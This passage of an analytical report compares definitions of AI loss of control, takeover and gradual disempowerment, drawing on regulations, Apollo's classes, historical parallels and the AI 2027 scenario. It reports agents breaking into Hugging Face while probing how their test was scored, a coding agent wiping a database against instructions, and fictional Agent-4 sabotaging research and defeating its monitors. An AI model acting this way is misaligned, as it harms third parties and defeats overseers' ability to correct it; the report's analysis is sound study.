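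The control loop could fail at each step. The government may be unable to detect the bias because its only figures come from the system under suspicion. Ministers may be unable to decide independently if they rely on similar systems to predict the effects of a change.

Requiring human approval would not necessarily help. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea ran an advertising slogan that many people thought mocked the country's pro-democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, a generative AI tool helped write it. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without approval. A tax office that approved thousands of AI decisions a day could easily become as careless.

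Even a well-informed government might be unable to intervene. Parliament could order a return to human assessment and find that the old forms, procedures and local offices no longer exist.

Some invented numbers show how capacity affects the date. If an inspector takes two years to train and each experienced inspector can train three others at a time, the workforce can quadruple every two years. The country then needs six years to get back to 50,000 inspectors if it starts from 2,000, eight years if it starts from 200, and twelve if it starts from 20.

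If the government has to switch the AI system off immediately and can borrow enough to survive for two years, it needs 12,500 experienced inspectors on the day it decides. It lost the ability to do this when the number of experienced inspectors fell below 12,500, perhaps years before anyone wanted to. But if the AI system can safely keep running while people train, even 20 inspectors may be enough.

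Other countries might not be able to help much. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for business access to large language models by late 2025. If neighbouring countries had built their tax systems on the same few models, those systems could have the same faults at the same time.

The last requirement is that the parts work together. The finance ministry may want to avoid losing revenue, the supplier may want to keep its contract, and rival countries may offer lower taxes to companies that leave. Each could act reasonably by its own standards, and together they could defeat the reform without any AI system resisting it.

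Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations introduce AI in small, reversible steps and keep a fallback. In this example, the country might permanently employ 12,500 inspectors it did not normally need. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value such measures sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them. Countries that paid for human oversight could also fall behind countries that did not.

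### Could people wait and respond later?

Davidson thinks it makes sense to leave much of this work until later. An AI takeover or a coup might become apparent only when it is too late to respond, and powerful opponents would be trying to make it succeed. But a gradual loss would give people time to study the problem as it developed, and they could use advanced AI to help solve it. If everyone were heading for absolute disempowerment, they would all have a very strong reason to prevent it.

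This is a good argument about harms that people can see. But the tax example shows how a slow process can remove the means of responding before most people want to respond. Relative disempowerment would be particularly easy to miss, because incomes could be rising meanwhile.

Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they all lost power. If they had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. A commenter asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today. Another suggested that a leader might knowingly accept an AI takeover in a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then. Leaders who refused might lose their positions to people who accepted.

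The dispute is partly about how many people would have to agree. A few dozen leaders could plausibly do so, especially if they expected to deal with one another for many years. Agreement would be much harder if control were spread over hundreds of companies and several rival blocs, as Davidson imagines when he tries to make the strongest case for the paper.

### Handing decisions to aligned AI

Davidson also objects that delegation need not be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI systems might make better decisions on their behalf. He thinks refusing to hand over control to such systems could be a grave mistake.

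The four-part account partly supports him, because its criterion is whether people can set and achieve their goals, not whether they do the work or direct every AI system. People who delegated nearly everything could still be in control if they could change their goals and have the systems follow. Their control would depend mainly on whether they could also take the decisions back if the systems stopped following.

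A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in the discussion that Davidson should specify whom the government's AI systems would be aligned with. If they served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served one person, such as the president, a republic would become a personal dictatorship.

Davidson expects people to keep economic power even without wages, because they would own the capital and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between them might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. He accepts that this points to an extreme concentration of wealth among a few people. His critics answer that ownership would then depend even more on the state. A pensioner who loses his pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings,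 he has no wages to live on.

Legal ownership may also bring little control. The same author used the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors collected customs in the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could use the money. Officials still collect them in his name, but he no longer decides how to spend them.

A commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. This history looks more like the usual picture of AI takeover, with violence in some countries and surrender in others. The objection is persuasive about kings, but less so about the landed aristocracy, which David Duvenaud, another author of the paper, discussed in an interview with Wiblin.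 English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, but they mostly did not share in the new wealth, so their relative power declined without anyone taking their estates.

### How likely is a gradual loss?

Davidson guesses that this path is about ten times less likely than the main alternatives, which are extreme concentration of power among humans and catastrophes caused by misaligned AI. His estimate covers only scenarios in which all humans lose power even though somebody has solved the technical problem of alignment. He finds a gradual loss more plausible if the AI systems are misaligned or if a small elite keeps control, but he counts those cases mainly under the other two risks.

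If a hundred people used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else, Davidson would call it a concentration of power, but society as a whole would still have lost its ability to correct course. A definition based on the loss of that ability could therefore include many of the outcomes that he distinguishes from gradual disempowerment.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies could assign millions of AI systems to research the problem, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. He argues that these systems would either be aligned enough to make progress or so misaligned that the danger would be an ordinary takeover. A critic replied that safer systems might perform much worse, so companies could know how to align AI and still choose not to, for fear of losing to competitors. Davidson considered it possible that slight misalignment would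 persist, and when he wrote out the strongest case for a gradual loss, he found it more convincing than he had expected.

Others put the risk much higher. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if developers align AI with its users. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

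These figures are personal judgements about different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. Critch's estimate includes only outcomes in which humans go extinct, whether or not alignment is solved. Davidson's also includes outcomes that humans survive, but only if alignment is solved. One critic objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the alternatives, and Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

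### Bengal, 1757 to 1858

Bengal under the British East India Company shows how a country can lose self-government through its administration. Unlike the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, this loss began with violence, and the Company was seeking money and power. In June 1757 the Company's army defeated the nawab, the ruler of Bengal, at Plassey, after the Company had conspired with one of his commanders, Mir Jafar. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab, and Bengal kept its court and its own officials.

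In 1765 the Mughal emperor, Bengal's nominal overlord, granted the East India Company the right to collect the province's revenue. Indian officials did the collecting until 1772, when the Company took direct charge. In 1858, after a large rebellion in northern India, the British Parliament transferred the government of India from the Company to the Crown. Bengal still had a nawab, but he no longer governed it.

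Each of these dates marks the loss of something different. After Plassey, the nawab could no longer safely pursue goals that the Company opposed, but he still had revenue and officials. Mir Qasim, whom the Company put in Mir Jafar's place in 1760, used that revenue and those officials to build up an army, then went to war with the Company in 1763 and lost. From 1765 the Company controlled the money that another attempt would have needed, and when famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the Company decided how much revenue to demand. The change of 1858 mattered in law, but Bengal's own rulers had lost the ability to change course long before then.

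The date also depends on whose ability to correct course counts. Peasants in Bengal had no say in the nawab's policies in 1756, so they could not have lost that ability at the Battle of Plassey in 1757.

A definition based on the ability to correct course gives a range of dates for the same reasons. The parts of this ability can fail at different times, most weaken gradually, and some groups lose them before others. A historian could date the loss to the first serious failure, or to the point when the parts still working could no longer restore the rest. The later date is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by irreversible, but it is very hard to identify unless somebody tries to recover and fails, as Mir Qasim did. A society comfortable with its AI systems might never try.

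## What governments and regulators call loss of control

Regulators need a term that a company or an official can apply to a particular AI system within days, because they cannot wait decades to learn whether people have permanently lost power. Most of them use "loss of control", but they do not agree on what it means. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date" and said it covered a "very wide spectrum". The paper points out that a chatbot that gets around one of its safety rules has technically escaped control. Earlier writers on AI safety had treated loss of control as a single threshold, beyond which humanity faced an existential risk.

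Other industries also use "loss of control" loosely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that it can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, a missing radioactive source or the nuclear chain reaction at Chernobyl. A pilot may bring the aircraft back within seconds, whereas the explosion at Chernobyl was irreversible. Official definitions for AI differ mainly on whether recovery must be impossible.

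### The official wordings

The European Union describes loss of control without mentioning recovery. In July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists loss of control among four risks that companies must always consider, and describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists irreversibility separately, as one of six characteristics that can contribute to a risk but are not essential to it.

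AI products already on sale may meet this wording. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Neither user could reliably direct the system. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code was meant to cover such small events, because it classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. This is a sensible reading of the Code as a whole, but it limits the definition by the scale of the harm, and people could still recover from a very large harm.

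The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control more strictly. Independent experts write the report with advice from a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The 2025 edition defined loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) changed the definition to cases where nobody controls the systems any longer and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible".

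The two editions would classify some events differently. Suppose engineers know they can stop an AI system, but only by cutting power to half a country for a month. This would not count as loss of control under the 2025 definition, because they have a clear path to regaining control, but it would under the 2026 definition, because that path is extremely costly. Now suppose a system hides for a week before an engineer finds it and switches it off with one command. That week would count under the 2025 definition, because nobody could see a path to regaining control, but not under the 2026 definition, because regaining control was never extremely costly.

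The new wording gives no figure for "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency planning, adopts it anyway because it limits the planning to catastrophic and existential risks. The paper treats losses of control that would be extremely costly to reverse separately from those that would be impossible to reverse. It also notes that an irreversible loss need not end in extinction, since people might survive but be completely marginalised, which would be close to permanent disempowerment.

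The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities agreed through an international meeting in 2025, used almost the same language as the first International AI Safety Report, referring to advanced systems "such as AGI" operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) pays more attention to what might come earlier. It treats behaviour that undermines human control, which already makes safety testing harder, as an early warning of loss of control.

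California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify, respond to and report. The loss counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, but it does not have to be permanent.

A federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. An AI system meets the bill's definition, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, if it acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without permission, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues different goals, subverts oversight, or behaves unpredictably in any other way "so as to be harmful to humanity". The harm condition most naturally applies only to the last item, so a system that ignored a trivial instruction would qualify.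 If a court applied the condition to the whole list, very few events would qualify.

*Signals in the Noise*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses an intermediate definition. Loss of control requires that the operator can no longer prevent or limit unwanted outcomes, or can no longer return the system to "a previous safe state". The paper also grades warnings from 0 to 5, so an official does not have to choose between "in control" and "out of control" while an event is unfolding.

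### Active and passive loss of control

The International AI Safety Report also separates active from passive loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) summarises the difference. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors who delegate more. Eventually the decisions become so complex or opaque that people can no longer check them or step in effectively.

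Passive loss of control is close to gradual disempowerment, and most official wordings fit it poorly. Suppose AI systems have chosen the treatment for every patient in a hospital network for ten years. An engineer could still shut them down in a minute, so the network has kept at least one of the abilities in the EU's definition. But few of its doctors can still make a diagnosis without help, and many people would die if the systems were shut down. The 2026 wording of the International AI Safety Report covers this case better than the 2025 wording, because the network knows how to regain control but would cause extreme harm by doing so.

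A passive loss is also harder to date. An active loss usually involves something an AI system does, such as copying itself or attacking a computer network, and investigators can look for a record of it. The hospital network lost control through a long series of reasonable decisions to save money or time, so it has no such record.

Barrett and colleagues describe a related difference in speed. Some writers expect a decisive loss of control, an open and rapid takeover. Others expect an accumulative loss, in which threats and weaknesses build up until something triggers a collapse. An investigator would be tempted to date the loss to the trigger, even if people had become unable to prevent the collapse years before. An active loss need not be decisive, since an AI system could weaken its overseers slowly.

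Writers also disagree about whether losing control is harmful in itself. Barrett and colleagues report one view that it is, because of its psychological effect on people, whatever happens next. The more common view is that it creates a dangerous state that may lead to harm. If a developer loses control of a model in March and the model injures someone in June, the EU wording applies from March, while California's law would not treat it as a loss-of-control incident until June.

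### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to bring order to these definitions by examining how writers describe losing control of AI. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and kept those that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. From these they counted 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of the definitions in the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Most of the works reviewed never used the phrase "loss of control", so the classification depends on the researchers' judgement.

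Only 12 of the 40 scenarios were concrete enough for Stix and colleagues to estimate their economic cost. Four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four were a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption, and a case of mass manipulation. They found existing cost estimates for six of the 12 and made rough calculations for the rest.

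They plotted the 12 scenarios on a graph with two axes. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it is still spreading. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which does not include standing the fallen ones up again. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

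Extinction, costed at $550 trillion, scores 100. The cheapest scenario, costed at about $30 billion, scores 71. The scale is logarithmic, so an event costing a thousandth as much as extinction would still score 80.

The graph is the basis for three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe |
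| Strict loss of control | Maximum severity, impossible to contain | Existential catastrophe, such as human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national threats, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Eight scenarios fell into the bounded class and four into the strict class. None fell below the lower boundary, in the deviation class, so Stix and colleagues concluded that the term "loss of control" should not cover events that small.

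That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The works they reviewed were mostly about the effects of future AI progress, and people who write about that subject seldom describe an accident that costs $10 million. The absence of small scenarios reflects what these writers find worth discussing, but regulators may still have good reasons to record small losses of control.

A more basic problem is that the graph uses each scenario's economic cost for both severity and persistence, because Stix and colleagues found persistence hard to measure separately. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues argue that events which last longer usually cost more, which is true of blackouts and recessions. But the graph has no place for a war that destroys several cities in a day and then stops, which is severe but not persistent, or for an AI system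 that nobody could ever remove from a minor computer network, which would be persistent but not severe. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) overlook this limitation in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, where they describe bounded loss of control as having high severity and low persistence, although Apollo's definition says that it is difficult to contain.

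In principle, the strict class covers any permanent loss on the largest scale, but all four of its scenarios end in extinction. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They left out human disempowerment, the outcome at the centre of Carlsmith's definition, because they considered it too uncertain. An estimate in dollars might not capture it anyway, because the economic cost could be zero or even negative if AI systems took all power from people while the economy grew.

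The classes are still useful for deciding how urgently to respond, but they do not show when control is lost. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" and say the moment it happens may be hard to identify, especially in advance.

Stix and colleagues also describe an earlier condition, a "state of vulnerability". Society reaches it when AI systems have, or could obtain by themselves, enough resources, access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. This resembles Bostrom's endpoint, since the power exists before anyone uses it, but the systems need not be able to dominate the world or want to, because an ordinary malfunction could be enough to cause a loss of control. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state unless it manages the spread of AI carefully. Even if researchers solved alignment, malfunctions would remain possible,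 so people would have to keep preventing a loss of control indefinitely. They recommend limiting where companies deploy AI systems and which tools and permissions the systems have.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report and *Fortune*'s coverage, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack and moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It judged that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

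| Wording | Must recovery be out of reach? | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | Literally yes, but perhaps not as a systemic risk |
| International AI Safety Report and Singapore Consensus, 2025 | There must be no clear path to it | No, at least after 20 July |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | It must be extremely costly or impossible | No |
| California's SB 53 | No, but someone must die or be injured | No known death or injury |
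| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The operator must be unable to limit the harm or restore a safe state | Arguable during the attack, not afterwards |
| Apollo's classes | Only for strict loss of control | Deviation, unless losses exceeded about $1.4 billion |

The EU wording joins its three abilities with "or", so losing any one of them counts as loss of control. OpenAI did not reliably direct its agents in July, though it could evidently still shut them down. The agents also went beyond the scope of their test, which is enough by itself under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

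The 2026 International AI Safety Report would not count the break-in as a loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, but this was a modest cost for a company of its size. The 2025 wording gives a less certain answer for the days before 20 July. Until OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved, it had no reason to look for a way to stop them. If "clear" means clear to the people in charge, OpenAI may have lost control for up to nine days and then regained it. A definition meant for catastrophes presumably should not give that result.

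"Deviation" seems a mild word for hundreds of agents attacking a real company, but Apollo's classification depends on the cost and on how easily people could contain the agents, not on how the agents behaved. Stix and colleagues say that some deviations may be warnings of something worse. Casper and Mindermann's category of early warnings fits the break-in better than any of the full definitions.

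The EU Code's separate rules for reporting serious incidents are more definite. A company has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must give the incident's start and end dates, or its best approximation of them, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures.

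The company responsible for the incident therefore has a large say in when it officially ended. Restall found a similar problem in the Spanish conquests, where conquistadors who wanted a reward reported that their own work was complete. The Code offers some protection by also requiring the company to explain the causes to the EU's AI Office and keep its records for at least five years.

### What the evidence supports

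Nobody has documented a loss of control that people could not reverse, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments on what AI systems can do. In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues published a review of 19 such studies, covering eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control: acting autonomously, replicating, pursuing the wrong goal after training, persuading people, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, resisting shutdown, understanding their own situation, and deceiving people strategically.

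Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured the right property, covered enough of it and had findings likely to hold outside the laboratory. A study that failed badly on any of these counted as "speculative". If most of its ratings called for caution, it supported a verdict that the property was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its result. A stronger verdict required mostly good ratings.

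Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties as weakly plausible. They called replication speculative because the evidence was contradictory, and rated situational awareness, a system's understanding of its own circumstances, as weakly implausible. They summarise the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", but stress that this describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is small. They do not combine the eight ratings into a probability because nobody knows how the properties would work together.

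The verdicts depend partly on how strict the raters were. Stricter ratings would lower most of the properties to speculative. More generous ratings could raise autonomy and strategic deception to highly plausible, and would reverse the verdict on situational awareness.

That verdict already looks out of date, because the review includes only studies found by August 2025 and newer sources suggest otherwise. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and Casper and Mindermann treat this ability as a growing obstacle to safety testing. In the Hugging Face case, agents that tried to find out how their test was scored must have understood to some degree that they were being tested.

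The break-in is also relevant to the review's main criticism, that most of the evidence comes from artificial settings. It began in a test, but the agents attacked a real company, and nobody had told them to. However, one incident cannot show how often such behaviour occurs or whether a more capable system would resist containment. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because the experiment could cause the harm.

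The review also provides little information about whether developers could recover control. Uuk and colleagues count control as lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, even if they could later regain control. Replication is most directly relevant to recovery because developers might be unable to find and remove copies running on other people's computers. Only two of the studies tested replication, and their results conflicted. The review does not cover passive loss of control, so its conclusion does not apply to the hospital network or to gradual disempowerment.

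### Authority that a state may recover

The closest historical parallel to most of these definitions is a state that loses effective authority over a territory and may later regain it. In 1864 rebellions broke out across Xinjiang, a Central Asian region that China's Qing dynasty had conquered about a century earlier, and within a few years the Qing had lost nearly all of it. Yaqub Beg, a military commander from the neighbouring state of Kokand, ruled much of the region from Kashgar, and in 1871 Russia occupied the Ili valley in the north.

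Under the EU's wording, the Qing dynasty had lost control of Xinjiang by 1870, because its officials could no longer direct anything there. The court disagreed about whether it had a clear path to regaining control. In 1874 the statesman Li Hongzhang argued that the dynasty should give up the region and spend the money on defending its coast. The general Zuo Zongtang wanted to reconquer it, and the court backed him. His army retook most of Xinjiang by early 1878. In an 1881 treaty, Russia agreed to return most of the Ili valley for nine million roubles.

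The loss of Xinjiang fits the wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report well, since recovery was possible but extremely costly. If Li Hongzhang had persuaded the Qing court not to retake the region, historians might now date its permanent loss to the 1860s, even though Yaqub Beg's position in 1874 would have been the same.

The Qing could pay for the campaign because they still held the rest of China, with its taxes and soldiers. OpenAI was in a similar position in July 2026, since it still had its staff and could stop the computers running its agents. A government that had handed its tax offices, banks and army to the AI systems it was trying to control would have much less to recover with.

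## Where the definitions give different verdicts on the same events

The main definitions can differ on whether an AI takeover has happened at all, and on when. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post from November 2026, Mowshowitz called it possible but unlikely that during 2027 humanity would pass "the full point of no return" or in effect lose control over the future. He was right to list these separately, because they need not happen together.

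The verdicts below are this report's own inferences from the wording of each definition, and the people who hold the definitions might disagree with them.

### Which endpoint implies which

If people have permanently lost power, humanity has also passed its point of no return. No human plan can prevent or undo a loss that is already permanent, so the point of no return came on that day at the latest. The reverse does not hold, since people can lose the means of reducing a risk and still escape harm by luck. A smaller group, such as Congress, reaches its own point of no return no later than humanity does. For the same harm and the same threshold, the dates therefore come in a fixed order:

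T(group) ≤ T(humanity) ≤ T(permanent disempowerment)

A decisive strategic advantage has no fixed place in this order. Whoever holds one may never use it, and many AI systems may together disempower people without any of them ever holding one.

Permanent disempowerment also ends society's ability to correct its course, at least on everything that AI systems decide. But society can lose that ability in other ways, for example if a few people come to rule everyone else. If society loses the ability while it happens to be on a safe course, it has not passed a point of no return, because no catastrophe lies ahead.

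Under the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, loss of control does not imply any of the other endpoints, because people may still be able to regain control at great cost. Disempowerment does not by definition imply an existential catastrophe either, and both Thorstad and Carlsmith make that step a separate premise. Human extinction ends human power and every chance of correcting course, but AI systems need not gain anything from it.

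### Five test cases

Five invented cases show where the definitions disagree:

- Never acts: one AI system could defeat all opposition at any time. It never does, and it keeps doing the work its operators give it.
- Mutual destruction: an AI system that could never have ruled the world escapes its operators and launches an attack that kills everyone and destroys the system itself.
- Powerless voters: many AI systems run a rich economy. Elections continue, but no result changes anything important.
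- Informed transfer: after years of public debate, people knowingly hand government to one AI system. They have no means of taking it back if the system stops listening.
- Human rulers: ten people use obedient AI systems to seize power over every country.

In the table, "point of no return" means the point of no return for humanity as a whole, "harm" means an existential catastrophe, and "loss of control" follows the 2026 wording of its definition.

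| Definition | Never acts | Mutual destruction | Powerless voters | Informed transfer | Human rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Point of no return | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Permanent disempowerment | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
| Loss of the ability to correct course | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
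| Loss of control | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Existential catastrophe | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

None of the five cases gets the same verdict from all six definitions.

Someone who knew that the system in the first case would never act would see no catastrophe to prevent, and so no point of no return. The people living alongside it could not know this, and their only protection would be an order to shut down, which it could refuse. Whether they count as disempowered depends on whether the mere ability to control people is a form of domination, a view Bales discusses. Carlsmith's premise more clearly excludes this case, because it requires AI systems to seek power and this one has not.

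Sotala's case of mutual destruction is a catastrophe for humans that leaves nobody in control. Carlsmith writes that people could end up permanently disempowered "relative to the power-seeking systems we've created", but after this attack no such systems exist. A reader could exclude the case because no system took power over people, or include it because people lost their power when they died.

The powerless voters are harder to classify because their AI systems may never have sought power. Carlsmith accepts that such systems may cause a lot of harm. But they would not try to keep their power when people tried to stop them, so he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. Kulveit and colleagues in effect supply a reason when they argue that companies and rival states might resist on the systems' behalf. If they are right, AI systems that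 never sought power could end up with nearly all of it, and Carlsmith's definition would not cover the case. Whether the case counts as loss of control depends on how much damage switching the systems off would do. The remaining two disputed cells depend on whether a comfortable life without political influence amounts to the destruction of humanity's potential.

People in the AI industry were arguing about informed transfers in late 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that critics accused Anthropic of "handoverism", a plan to give AI power over the future, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. Mowshowitz thinks the company has no plan at all. In *AI #197* he opposes a handover but expects strong pressure for one once somebody builds superintelligence, because every known alternative looks worse in some way.

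If he is right, people might approve a transfer with full knowledge but very little choice. Carlsmith's definition excludes intended transfers, but whether it should exclude this one is unclear. Davidson and his critics would probably disagree about whether people can still correct course, since people can redirect this system only as long as it cooperates.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats a person's use of AI to gain power as misuse, separate from power-seeking by AI systems. The official definitions of loss of control also leave out the ten rulers, because somebody controls their systems. Bostrom's definition includes them, since a human project can hold a decisive strategic advantage. Whether their rule is an existential catastrophe depends on how long it lasts and how they use their power. As long as any of the ten could give up power, part of humanity can still prevent the worst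 outcome.

### Dating the race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They expect many of its details to be wrong, and they considered the "race" ending the more likely of its two endings. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) find in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if a recent METR estimate is right, the acceleration caused by AI is now five months ahead of the scenario.

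In September 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any person. Agent-4 secretly sabotages research that might expose or correct its goals. Its predecessor, Agent-3, finds evidence of the sabotage, and researchers describe the evidence in a memo that someone leaks to the press. In October a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power, and officials almost always accept its advice. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which the two existing systems have designed to serve their own interests. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills most people with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors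 with drones.

The definitions date the takeover as follows:

| Definition | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, EU wording | September 2027 | Agent-4 sabotages research while appearing to obey |
| Point of no return for the worried researchers | October 2027 | They lose the committee vote |
| Point of no return for humanity | December 2027 | The last plausible chance passes |
| Loss of the ability to correct course | Mid-2028 | Agent-5 has defeated its monitors and advises the people who should restrain it |
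| Loss of control, 2026 wording | During 2028 | The economy and armed forces come to depend on Agent-5 |
| Decisive strategic advantage | 2028 or 2029 | The American and Chinese systems combine, or Consensus-1 replaces them |
| Permanent disempowerment | 2029 | Leaders only pretend to lead |
| Existential catastrophe | December 2027 or mid-2030 | Good futures become unreachable, or people die |

These dates span almost three years. The earliest is also the weakest, because OpenBrain could still have shut Agent-4 down in September 2027.

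*AI 2027* calls December 2027 "probably the last month" in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), Lifland likewise puts the point of no return in late 2027. But a footnote in *AI 2027* says that people still had nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities then, and that a reckless move by Agent-5 might have led them to stop it permanently. People were very unlikely to decide to use these means, though they could have won with them. A definition that counts every physically possible plan would therefore put the point of no return in 2028 or later.

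When it becomes too late to prevent a takeover also depends on who is trying to prevent it. The researchers have no way to do so after October, but the US president still has one in November, when China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop while America is winning, and he lets the race continue.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 does not yet have a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's endpoint, in December 2027. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it continues to work through the existing political system. The point of no return therefore comes before Bostrom's endpoint, which weakens the case for treating that endpoint as the last moment when people can affect the outcome.

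The scenario dates the agreement to 2029, but Lifland, speaking from memory, placed it in 2028, as does the video summary by 80,000 Hours. The video describes the switch to Consensus-1 as the last moment before control passes to "a single unrivaled entity", so anyone who dates the takeover by the creation of a singleton would get a different year from the video than from the scenario.

### Capacity or exercise

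Some definitions date a takeover from the moment when an AI system could win, and others from the moment when it uses its power. These dates differ in *AI 2027*, where the winning system waits before using its power. Lifland explains that once it could win, the system has little to fear from people and loses very little by delaying, so it first builds enough factories and robots to survive without people. He adds that he and his coauthors did not think much about the exact length of the wait. Pimpale's argument about competition suggests that systems would act as soon as they could, in which case the choice of definition would hardly matter.

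The capacity view would be stronger if people repeatedly failed to take power away from systems that had gained it. Cases in which such power lapsed, as the American nuclear monopoly did, support the exercise view. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent, because keeping people alive might take it few resources. If Consensus-1 had spared people, its exercise of power would still have been complete by 2029, without any dramatic event in 2030.

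Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes warnings from November 2026 that reflect both views. Paul Christiano saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or that "the government is overthrown". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expected systems produced by a cycle of AI improving AI to be able to overpower civilisation in a conflict. Everyone would notice if a government were overthrown, but not everyone would notice when an AI system became able to overthrow it.

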